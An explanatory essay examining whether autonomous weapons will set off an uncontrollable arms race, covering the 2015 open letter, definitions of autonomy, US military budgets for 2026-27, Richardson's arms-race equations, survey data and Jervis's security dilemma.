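# Will autonomous weapons cause an uncontrollable arms race? The arguments that they will not, and the replies

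## The 2015 warning and what "uncontrollable" means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had them since the 1980s to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at, and newer kinds include drones that search for targets. An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up arms in response to each other at an abnormally fast rate, though scholars disagree about how fast is abnormal. Since 2015, AI researchers and security scholars have argued over whether autonomous weapons will set off such a race, and whether anyone could still control it once it started.

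Most of them defend or dispute the warning in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which a group of researchers announced on 28 July 2015 at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, hosted the text and verified the signatures. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), the political scientist Frank Sauer wrote that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak also signed, and the institute counts 34,378 signatures in total.

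### The argument of the letter

The arms-race argument takes up only part of one of the letter's four short paragraphs. The signatories thought states would be able to deploy autonomous weapons within "years, not decades", and that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, which depend on materials that few states can make, autonomous weapons need nothing costly or scarce, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the cheap Soviet assault rifle that armies and rebels carry all over the world. The signatories thought it only a matter of time before the weapons reached the black market and, through it, terrorists, warlords and dictators who want a tighter grip on their own people. Such buyers would find them well suited to assassination,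 or to killing the members of one ethnic group.

The signatories ended by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is a standard from treaty talks that requires people to keep real control over the use of force, though governments and campaigners define it differently.

The prediction is conditional. The signatories held that one major power's decision would be enough to start a race, but that a ban could still prevent it. As precedents, they cited the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers, all of which scientists in the relevant fields had supported. The Future of Life Institute letter does not use the word "uncontrollable".

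The signatories explained why the weapons would be cheap but said little about why rivals would follow the first mover. Heather Roff, a security scholar who helped draft the letter, offered an explanation a month later in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*. She argued from relative gains, the idea that a state measures its position against its rivals, so a rival's advance counts as a loss even when the state's own forces are as strong as before. She quoted Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who had warned that the US would be less able to deter a conventional war if its technical superiority eroded too far. By this reasoning, once US forces can fight with swarms of inexpensive unmanned machines, competitors will want to do the same, and each will keep trying to extend its advantage for fear of losing it.

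Roff added that entry costs little, since a computer the size of a credit card sold for $30. While the leading states chase better AI, older and cruder systems become easier for everyone else to obtain. This links the race among great powers to terrorists getting the weapons. The letter makes both predictions but explains less of the connection between them.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, put more weight on speed. A remotely piloted drone has to wait while a signal travels to its operator, the operator thinks, and the command travels back. A drone that decides for itself avoids this delay, so the remotely piloted one is likely to lose a fight between the two. Robert Work had said in 2016 that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, except in areas such as cyber defence where events move faster than people can react.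 He also conceded that the United States might not keep to this policy if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the usual reference point. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input before attacking.

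The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one for use only against targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile sent against a tank column that an officer has identified is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

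The definition has changed little since the Pentagon first issued it in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer version drops the word "human" before "operator", although the glossary still describes an operator as a person. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

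People who disagree on most other points accept some version of this wording. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variants of it used by the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against such weapons. However, the wording is too broad.

The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a warship's last line of defence against missiles, has been in the fleet since the 1980s. It detects an incoming missile and fires at it faster than any sailor could. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. It is also fixed to a ship, shoots at incoming objects within preset limits, and has a crew standing by to stop it.

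The V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, also fits the definition. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It carries its own sensors and software and can operate where jamming has cut the radio link. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator in a position to intervene.

The ship's gun and the drone differ in degree: how large an area the weapon may search and for how long, what it may attack, how cluttered the surroundings are, and whether anyone can call it off. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call the gun "automatic" and to keep "autonomous" for machines that operate in open, changing environments, but they admit that many systems are hard to classify as either. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised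 systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles or vessels from sudden attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people.

Human choices also move a weapon along this scale. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with others of its kind. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. With different settings and standing orders, much the same machine could become an autonomous weapon.

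Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, think it is a mistake to look for a yes-or-no test for autonomy. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they complained that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They would rather ask, "How autonomous is it?" They don't count AI systems that recommend targets to commanders as weapons, because people decide whether to act on the recommendation and which weapon to send.

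Horowitz and Kahn argue that this confusion partly caused the public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026, because Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" was narrower than the Pentagon's category. In War on the Rocks in 2025, Horowitz proposed that people stop talking about humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The phrases suggest continuous supervision, but soldiers don't continuously supervise many ordinary weapons after firing them either. He would instead emphasise the judgment of the people who authorise force before the weapon is launched.

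Diplomats have also had little success. Government experts in Geneva agreed in September 2026 on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it might cover sensors and computers merely because they could feed data to such a weapon. In November, states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

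The definition matters to the arms-race claim because it settles what the race is supposed to be in. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) objected that the 2015 signatories had used only part of the Pentagon's definition, leaving out supervised systems, and had treated "autonomous weapon", "AI weapon" and "AI arms" as synonyms. A weapon may use AI to plan its route while a person decides on every attack, and an autopilot provides some autonomy but may need no AI. A government that spends heavily on military AI may therefore be buying few autonomous weapons, and whether such spending amounts to an arms race is a separate question.

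### Build-up, spread and the fighting itself

Writers on both sides talk of things escaping control, but they do not always mean the same things. Altmann and Sauer separate the danger of arms races and proliferation from the danger of crises and escalation. Arms races and proliferation can also happen separately, so governments or commanders might lose control of three things.

An arms race can mean a build-up of arms by states that already have them. The security dilemma drives this kind of race, because what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond. For example, autonomous submarines that a navy buys to guard its own coast can also threaten a neighbour's. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, described how one side's deployment can prompt a response, which then prompts a still larger deployment by the first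 side. Such a build-up is out of control when each government would prefer to stop but none dares to stop alone.

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states or armed groups. (Altmann and Sauer call this "horizontal proliferation" and use "vertical proliferation" for build-up.) Governments have tried to contain the spread of nuclear weapons with a treaty and export controls on the specialised materials and equipment a bomb requires. Autonomy offers fewer points of control because it depends largely on software, which anyone who has it can copy and thieves can steal over a network.

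The people directing the fighting can also lose control of it. Escalation is a move from peace to war, or to a wider or more violent war, and it is inadvertent when nobody intended it. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A weapon weakens crisis stability when it rewards a side for attacking before it has had time to check what is happening. Altmann and Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones close together during a tense standoff, each with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. Fighting could then begin without an order from either government.

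An argument against one of these dangers may not apply to the others. Nuclear weapons set off an enormous build-up but stayed in the hands of a few states, and Ganascia and colleagues used that precedent against the letter. They considered a great-power race probable, and thought it possible that autonomous weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs, but doubted that both would happen, because weapons that only a major power can afford to develop would not quickly become cheap enough for everyone. If development does stay that expensive, terrorists would have to wait for their drones, perhaps for a long time. But the great powers could still race, and two of their swarms could still start a war by misreading a reflection.

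If military budgets are growing at an ordinary pace, that would be evidence against a runaway build-up, but we still wouldn't know what a militia could do with a commercial drone and copied software. Similarly, a treaty that froze every arsenal at its present size would not make the machines in those arsenals any slower to fire.

The three are not fully independent, however. Altmann and Sauer point out that the Cold War arms race produced missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which made each side more afraid of a first strike, and that this fear gave both sides a reason to put nuclear missiles on submarines. They also accept that the escalation they describe would occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons. The danger in the fighting therefore depends on at least some spread of the weapons.

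### Who disputes the warning and who defends it

The critics include the AI researchers Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University and Catherine Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. They and the philosopher Thomas Powers wrote a reply to the letter, objecting that its signatories claimed more than the science supported. Roff, Horowitz and Paul Scharre study war and military policy, and much of their disagreement is about whether "arms race" is a good description of what states are doing.

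Three AI researchers on the other side have campaigned for the warning since 2015: Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer defend the warning on strategic grounds. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours restrictions on autonomous weapons.

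Few of these people agree with everything their "side" is assumed to believe. Scharre denies that countries are building up weapons in an arms race, but he still warns of fighting at machine speed. Roff helped to draft the 2015 warning but later argued that the competition in AI was not an arms race.

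## Whether military AI spending amounts to an arms race

In 2019 Heather Roff wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the arms-race label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre took up her objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military competition in AI fails the test scholars use for an arms race, mainly on spending, though budgets have changed a great deal since then.

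### The argument from definitions

Scharre first argues that AI is not a weapon. He compares it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies use but nobody would call arms. Countries may well be racing to adopt such a technology, and those that adopt it slowly can fall far behind. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by only 7% in Russia, which did not. Europe's industrial lead later became a military one. But that contest was over factories and productivity, and Scharre expects the larger long-term gains from AI to come likewise from civilian uses.

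AI can also go into weapons, so for the military part he uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth has to come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes. The rivals must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, and some look at the size of forces instead of budgets.

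Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably fit the rest of the definition, but they do not meet its spending criterion. Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the US spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. If that sum had grown by 50% in a year, twice the top of Wallace's range, the extra $2.5 billion would have raised the whole budget by about 0.35%. For AI spending alone to raise the budget by 10%, it would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $75 billion.

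The arithmetic is right, but it depends on measuring total military spending. By that measure, a technology that takes up less than 1% of the budget will hardly ever count as an arms race, however fast rivals are buying it. Growth in spending on a particular weapon seems a more natural measure of whether states are racing to acquire it. Scharre gave AI's share of spending for only one year, which shows that AI was not driving up defence budgets in 2020 but not how fast spending on military AI was growing.

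### The US budgets for 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2027, which began this October, the Pentagon (now called the Department of War) requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect its forces (*Overview*, 2026). That is 4% of its total request of $1,450 billion and nearly twelve times the 2020 estimate, although that estimate covers different things. However, $46.0 billion would pay for computing infrastructure such as data centres. The remaining $12.5 billion is 0.9% of the total request, close to the share that Scharre found. Whether AI spending has risen sharply therefore depends largely on whether data centres count as arms. By Scharre's reasoning they do not, but the Pentagon's budget document introduces the infrastructure project with the words "To win the AI arms race".

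Spending on autonomy has changed more. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy a separate section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Of that, $9.4 billion was for aircraft and $1.2 billion for the underlying software. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.0 billion, four times as much, plus $20.6 billion for defences against drones.

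Most of the new money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that absorbed a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the office for fiscal 2027, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026).

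Congress has not granted this money. The Pentagon put only $1 billion of DAWG's request in its ordinary budget and left the other $53.6 billion to reconciliation, a procedure for passing spending outside the annual defence bill. By September a reconciliation bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Senate appropriators released their own draft defence bill in November, as Lawrence reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG's work, spread across the military services. The Pentagon was still running on a stopgap funding measure in mid-November, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress,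 deputy director argues* (2026).

The result of the test for autonomous systems therefore depends on Congress. The table compares three outcomes with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for 2026, assuming Congress grants the ordinary request in full. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Outcome for fiscal 2027 | Spending on autonomous and remotely operated systems | Growth on the 2026 request | Addition to the total 2026 defence budget |
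|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request only | $14.8bn | 10% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary request plus the Senate's $3bn for DAWG | $17.8bn | 33% | 0.4% |
| Full request, including reconciliation | $54.0bn | 303% | 4.0% |

Measured against the total military budget, as Wallace would measure it, spending on autonomy would not amount to an arms race even if Congress granted the full request. The request would still add 4% to the budget, about as much as Wallace expected all military spending to grow in a normal year. Spending on autonomy itself grows by at least 10% in all three cases.

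However, only the full request clearly passes, because $13.4 billion probably understates what the Pentagon had available to spend in 2026. A July 2025 law added $15 billion to scale up low-cost weapons and related technology, as Cushman reported in *Pentagon Budget 2026*. The Department of War says its 2027 request would triple spending on drones and counter-drone technology, which implies about $25 billion in 2026. The ordinary 2027 request for both is about $21 billion, so spending could fall if reconciliation fails and Congress adds nothing.

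The defence budget as a whole has passed Wallace's threshold. It rose 17%, from $861.9 billion in 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026, and the Pentagon has requested another 44% for 2027. Autonomy accounts for less than a tenth of that requested increase. A much larger share, $113.1 billion, would go to minerals, factories and other parts of the defence industry.

Nearly all of the 2026 growth came from one-off money, since the regular budget grew by about 1%. The 2027 request could also be a one-year surge, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Scharre describes an arms race as a spiral, and one big jump is weak evidence of a spiral. The Senate's bill would be the largest regular defence budget in American history after inflation, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense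 Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that it would come to 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

It is also hard to tell how much of the autonomy money would buy autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's category includes remotely piloted machines, and the 2026 request spread the funds over 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion in reconciliation money. Less than a third, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion is for shooting down hostile drones and $13.5 billion is for logistics, with the rest going to training, personnel and the software that lets machines work together. The department describes all of it as a multi-year investment, so the Pentagon would not spend it all in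 2027 even if Congress approved it at once.

### The other countries, and Scharre's later view

An arms race needs at least two rivals, and public figures for the others are much worse. China announces a total defence budget but publishes no figure for AI or autonomous weapons. The total grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than the rates in his arms races. An outsider cannot tell from the total whether Chinese spending on autonomous drones is flat or doubling every year.

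According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Each is responding to the other, but they have been at war since 2022, and countries at war buy more weapons whether or not they were racing beforehand. European governments are also raising their defence budgets, because of Russia's invasion and because the US government wants its allies to spend 5% of national income on defence. Most of that rearmament has little to do with autonomous weapons.

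Wallace also required the growth to come from competition with a rival, so a state that modernises its forces is not automatically in an arms race. American officials explaining the drone request in April talked mostly about what they had seen in Ukraine, DefenseScoop reported in *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). DAWG's director has said that an adversary can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, and that the United States is losing that exchange. A navy with this problem would have reason to buy drones even if China bought none. But many of DAWG's drones are for the Pacific, where the rival is China.

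Scharre's conclusion still holds for AI as a whole, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. US spending on autonomous drones would now meet a growth test if Congress passed the full request, but evidence on Chinese spending is missing. Public budgets therefore neither prove nor rule out an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Scharre maintained his view in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", meaning that the advantage goes to the military whose organisation can use the technology. The drone programme's troubles partly support him. DAWG's director found one Special Forces group operating six to eight different unmanned systems, each requiring its own skills, and wanted to cut them to one or two. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation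 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that Hegseth, the defence secretary, also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, but that its start-up money also depends on reconciliation.

### What budgets miss

Rivals can compete hard without spending more. The Pentagon's director of force structure said in April that drones and defences against them now change "in a timeframe of weeks". Two armies with flat budgets could rewrite their guidance software every month to counter each other's jamming, and Wallace's test would not detect it. Spending is also a poor guide to quality. The $53.6 billion request is larger than Ukraine's entire defence budget, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*, but American generals are studying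 Ukraine to learn how to fight with drones.

Software is also cheap to copy. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, point out that OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Seeing that the approach worked was enough to redirect rivals' efforts. If the same is true of military software, one side's advance can bring a quick, cheap response from the other, and budgets will understate how closely the two are competing. This applies less to hardware. A drone still needs a motor and an airframe, and Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades.

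Arbel and Tokson nevertheless deny that there is a race, chiefly because AI competition has no finish line. That is a good answer to politicians who talk about "winning", but it does not apply to Wallace's definition, which does not require a finish line.

Private companies pay for most AI development. Scharre wrote that counting their spending would raise the total but make the phrase "arms race" even less apt, because most of that spending does not go into weapons. He is right about the label, but armed forces can use what the companies build. The Pentagon gives its whole workforce access to commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform, and its budget includes what it pays for that access but not the cost of developing the models. A military can therefore have a small AI budget and a large, fast-growing capability.

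Scharre himself identified the most important gap. Biologists use "arms race" for a runaway exchange of adaptations, as when prey evolve better camouflage and predators evolve better eyesight. Scharre thinks that autonomy could produce an "arms race in speed" of this kind. He quotes Robert Work, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines decide faster, "even if they're bad" at deciding. In such a race, each side automates more to keep up, neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with less control over a war that may be harder to stop.

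This race might hardly show up in a budget. If new settings and standing orders are enough to make a drone like Anduril's Altius autonomous, an air force could speed up its whole fleet in an afternoon without spending more.

### Danger without an arms race

Scharre thought "security dilemma" a more accurate term than "arms race", but he still worried that competition would lead militaries to field AI before they had tested it properly. His example of a rushed weapon is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. To keep to its schedule, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of them. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No rival was involved in this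 case, but the belief that China is about to field a weapon first could also lead a military to cut testing short.

The dispute over the term matters partly because the term may affect how states behave. Scharre advised governments not to talk of an AI arms race, since rivals who believe they are in one have a reason to cut corners. Arbel and Tokson think the label could create the security dilemma it is meant to describe, by leading each side to take the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. They quote Hegseth, who said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* (2022) also warns that a state that overestimates a rival may launch a build-up that does not suit its actual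 security situation. The definitional argument is useful against officials who use the phrase to hurry weapons into service.

Low spending on military AI offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons, because it does not show that they are well tested or that people will still decide when they fire. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming can be a sensible policy even when the other side is sure to respond. A budget that grew by 20% a year would therefore show that an arms race was under way, but not that governments had lost control of it.

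The definition also leaves out proliferation to armed groups. Wallace was writing about states of comparable strength, and a militia's drones would not appear in any defence budget.

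## When mutual arming levels off and when it keeps growing

Even a fast build-up can stop by itself, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. The best-known way to work out whether it will stop uses the equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who began modelling the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

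### Richardson's equations

Richardson assumed that a country adds arms in response to its rival's, cuts back as its own arms become a burden, and also has reasons to arm that have nothing to do with the rival's arsenal. For two countries, A and B, he wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the two levels change. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly A responds to B's arms and B to A's. The terms a and b measure "fatigue", which is how much a country's existing arms slow further growth. The terms g and h, which Richardson called "grievances", cover every other reason to arm, from an old quarrel to pressure from arms manufacturers.

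Suppose B adds one unit of arms and keeps it. A then adds arms until the extra burden cancels the extra threat, which takes k/a units. B responds to each of those with l/b units of its own, so its original unit leads it to add (k/a) × (l/b) more. If that product is below one, meaning ab exceeds kl, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger than the last and both arsenals grow without limit. They also never stop growing if kl equals ab, as long as the grievances are positive.

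Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which the two sides come to rest:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

As kl gets closer to ab, the bottom of each fraction shrinks towards zero and the resting level shoots up.

The table shows a symmetric case in which a and b are 0.5, g and h are 2, and both sides start at 10. The numbers are invented, and time is in years.

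| Reaction to the rival (k and l) | Further arms that one extra unit leads the same side to add | Resting level for each side | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 40 | 21.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | none | 61.5 |

Raising the reaction by half, from 0.3 to 0.45, quadruples the resting level. Raising it by another third removes the resting level altogether.

The middle case also shows a problem with Wallace's test, which is whether military spending grows by more than 10% a year. Each side's arms grow by about 15% in the first year and by more than 10% in each of the next two, yet this build-up will stop without a treaty or a change in either side's attitude. A better test is whether the yearly additions are getting larger. They shrink in the middle case, from 1.5 units to 1.4 and then 1.3, but rise when the reaction is 0.6, from 3.2 to 3.5 and then 3.9.

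Richardson thought arms races were dangerous when they were accelerating. Paul Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, points out that later researchers have mostly measured their speed and ignored their acceleration. Detecting acceleration requires several years of figures, but the Pentagon has only had a separate budget section for autonomy since its 2026 request.

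Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable arms race even if any two of them alone would have a stable one. Suppose three countries each react at 0.3 to each of the other two. Each is now responding to twice as many arms, so its own arms grow as they would against one rival at a reaction of 0.6. Starting from 10, all three reach 61.5 after ten years, whereas any two of them alone would have stayed at 10. The United States, China and Russia might be in this position, but only if each responds to both of the others.

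### What autonomous weapons might do to each term

Nobody can calculate these terms for autonomous weapons from public figures, because China does not publish its spending on them. Some measurements exist of what the weapons cost and how people feel about military AI, but how governments respond is mostly conjecture.

Autonomous drones can be very cheap next to the ships and tanks they attack. Their prices can be measured, but it is a guess that low prices would weaken fatigue, the drag on a build-up. Even a small drop in fatigue could keep the race from settling. If a and b fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the middle case, ab would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, below kl at about 0.20.

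However, a cheaper drone is less of a burden only if x measures the number of drones. If x measures spending, a dollar spent on drones is as much of a burden as a dollar spent on anything else, and the Pentagon's $54 billion request shows that a large force of cheap machines can be expensive. Smith adds that a and b could also stand for bureaucratic inertia. The Pentagon has had trouble spending the money it already has, so fatigue in that sense may still be fairly high.

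Hidden software could strengthen the reaction terms. A satellite photograph can show a row of drones but not whether they need an operator's permission to attack, and a nervous planner may assume that they don't. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that peaceful states can safely keep fewer arms when a rival would need time to build offensive weapons and could not hide them. New software can be installed quickly and out of sight. But this is conjecture too, and secrecy could also weaken the reaction terms, since a government cannot respond to an improvement it doesn't know about.

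Countermeasures could help mutual arming level off or keep it growing. When one side learns to jam the other's drones, part of the other's arsenal becomes useless, which has the same effect as higher fatigue. That side may then order better drones, which is a stronger reaction. This cycle of adaptation is well documented in Ukraine, but no one has worked out its net effect on the size of the armies' arsenals.

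Battlefield losses also offset part of the reaction term, because the more weapons the enemy has, the more of one's own it destroys. If two countries at war react to each other at a rate of 0.6, but each side's weapons also destroy the other's at a rate of 0.15, the net rate is 0.45 and their stocks settle at 40. A steady arsenal in wartime is not a sign of restraint, since the factories could be running day and night to replace losses. Those losses may also leave grievances that outlast the war.

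Grievances (g) raise the level at which arming settles, but they cannot turn a stable build-up into a runaway one. American officials have explained their drone programme largely by what they saw in Ukraine. If that is the real reason, the programme counts mostly as part of g, and the United States would end up with more drones without necessarily having started a spiral with China. A spiral could still start if China responded strongly to the American drones and the United States then responded to China's.

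### Survey evidence on reactions

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on how people react. It analyses a survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

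People who worried more about AI were more supportive, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Each additional point of worry on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes. Seeing benefits in AI was associated with a larger increase (0.45 points), as were hawkish views on military force (0.17). The fully autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but people who worried more about AI were also more favourable to it.

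Jungherr and colleagues suggest this may reflect a security dilemma. People who think AI is dangerous may also expect rivals to build it, and conclude their country needs it too. Or people who rate the risks highly may just think AI is important, in both good and bad ways. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

Some other results fit the security-dilemma explanation badly. The questions about risk covered lost jobs, manipulated voters, loss of control and threats to humanity, but not rivals' weapons. People with little faith in international rules were less supportive, though one would expect the opposite if fear of rivals were behind the support. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan and the United States. Distrust of Russia did go with slightly more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, which looks more like a reaction to a threat.

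The survey shows that fear of AI does not reliably turn people against military AI, so governments cannot count on public worry to limit a build-up. The survey does not measure k or l, which depend on what governments buy.

### The security dilemma and the advantage of attack or defence

Richardson left open why some rivals react more strongly than others. Jervis explained much of the difference with the security dilemma. People can make themselves safer by putting bars on their windows without frightening the neighbours, but a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to raid another country's coast.

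A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces, shows this reasoning. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author reasoned that if both built one, Britain would have spent a lot of money to be "no better off than we are at present". But if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so on balance it was better to build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

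How strongly a state reacts depends partly on what it would lose by falling behind. A state that can survive a rival's head start can wait to see what the rival does. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet head start, while those who wanted the programme thought a Soviet lead would be a catastrophe. There is much the same disagreement over military AI, where Hegseth thinks moving too slowly is the bigger risk.

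Reactions also depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage. For arms races, Jervis put this in terms of how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the state must spend 60 cents, the rival needs only 36 cents to offset that, and the sums quickly dwindle. If it must spend $1.20, the rival's next step costs $1.44, and the sums keep growing. These are the 0.3 and 0.6 cases in the table. Jervis added the condition that neither state demands an unreasonable amount of security.

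A cheap drone can sink an expensive ship whether the ship is attacking a coast or defending one, so the low price of drones doesn't show that defence now has the advantage. Jervis described a similar case from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when missiles costing $20,000 destroyed tanks costing half a million. The first analyses concluded that defence was dominant again, and that states which cared only about protecting themselves could stay out of arms races. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis thought no firm judgment was possible.

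Jervis also asked whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. If it can, a peaceful country can arm without alarming anyone. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible, because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis, however, thought that weapons which cannot move or reach far into enemy territory are mainly defensive, and that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

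By this standard, a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles is mostly defensive, although it can also protect a fleet on its way to attack. Drones that search for targets are harder to classify, because they can stop a column of tanks or help it advance. A government could program its drones never to cross the border, but its neighbours could not easily check this, and the government could remove the limit later.

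If weapons for attack and defence look alike, as they often will with autonomous drones, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous" when attack has it, because even peaceful states must then buy the weapons an aggressor would buy. Arms races are likely, and states are likely to be tempted to strike first in a crisis. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. He also thought this was why Richardson's model fits the period well. If defence has the advantage, peaceful states can usually tolerate each other's arms and respond slowly. For autonomous weapons, governments' beliefs about the balance may again matter more than the actual balance.

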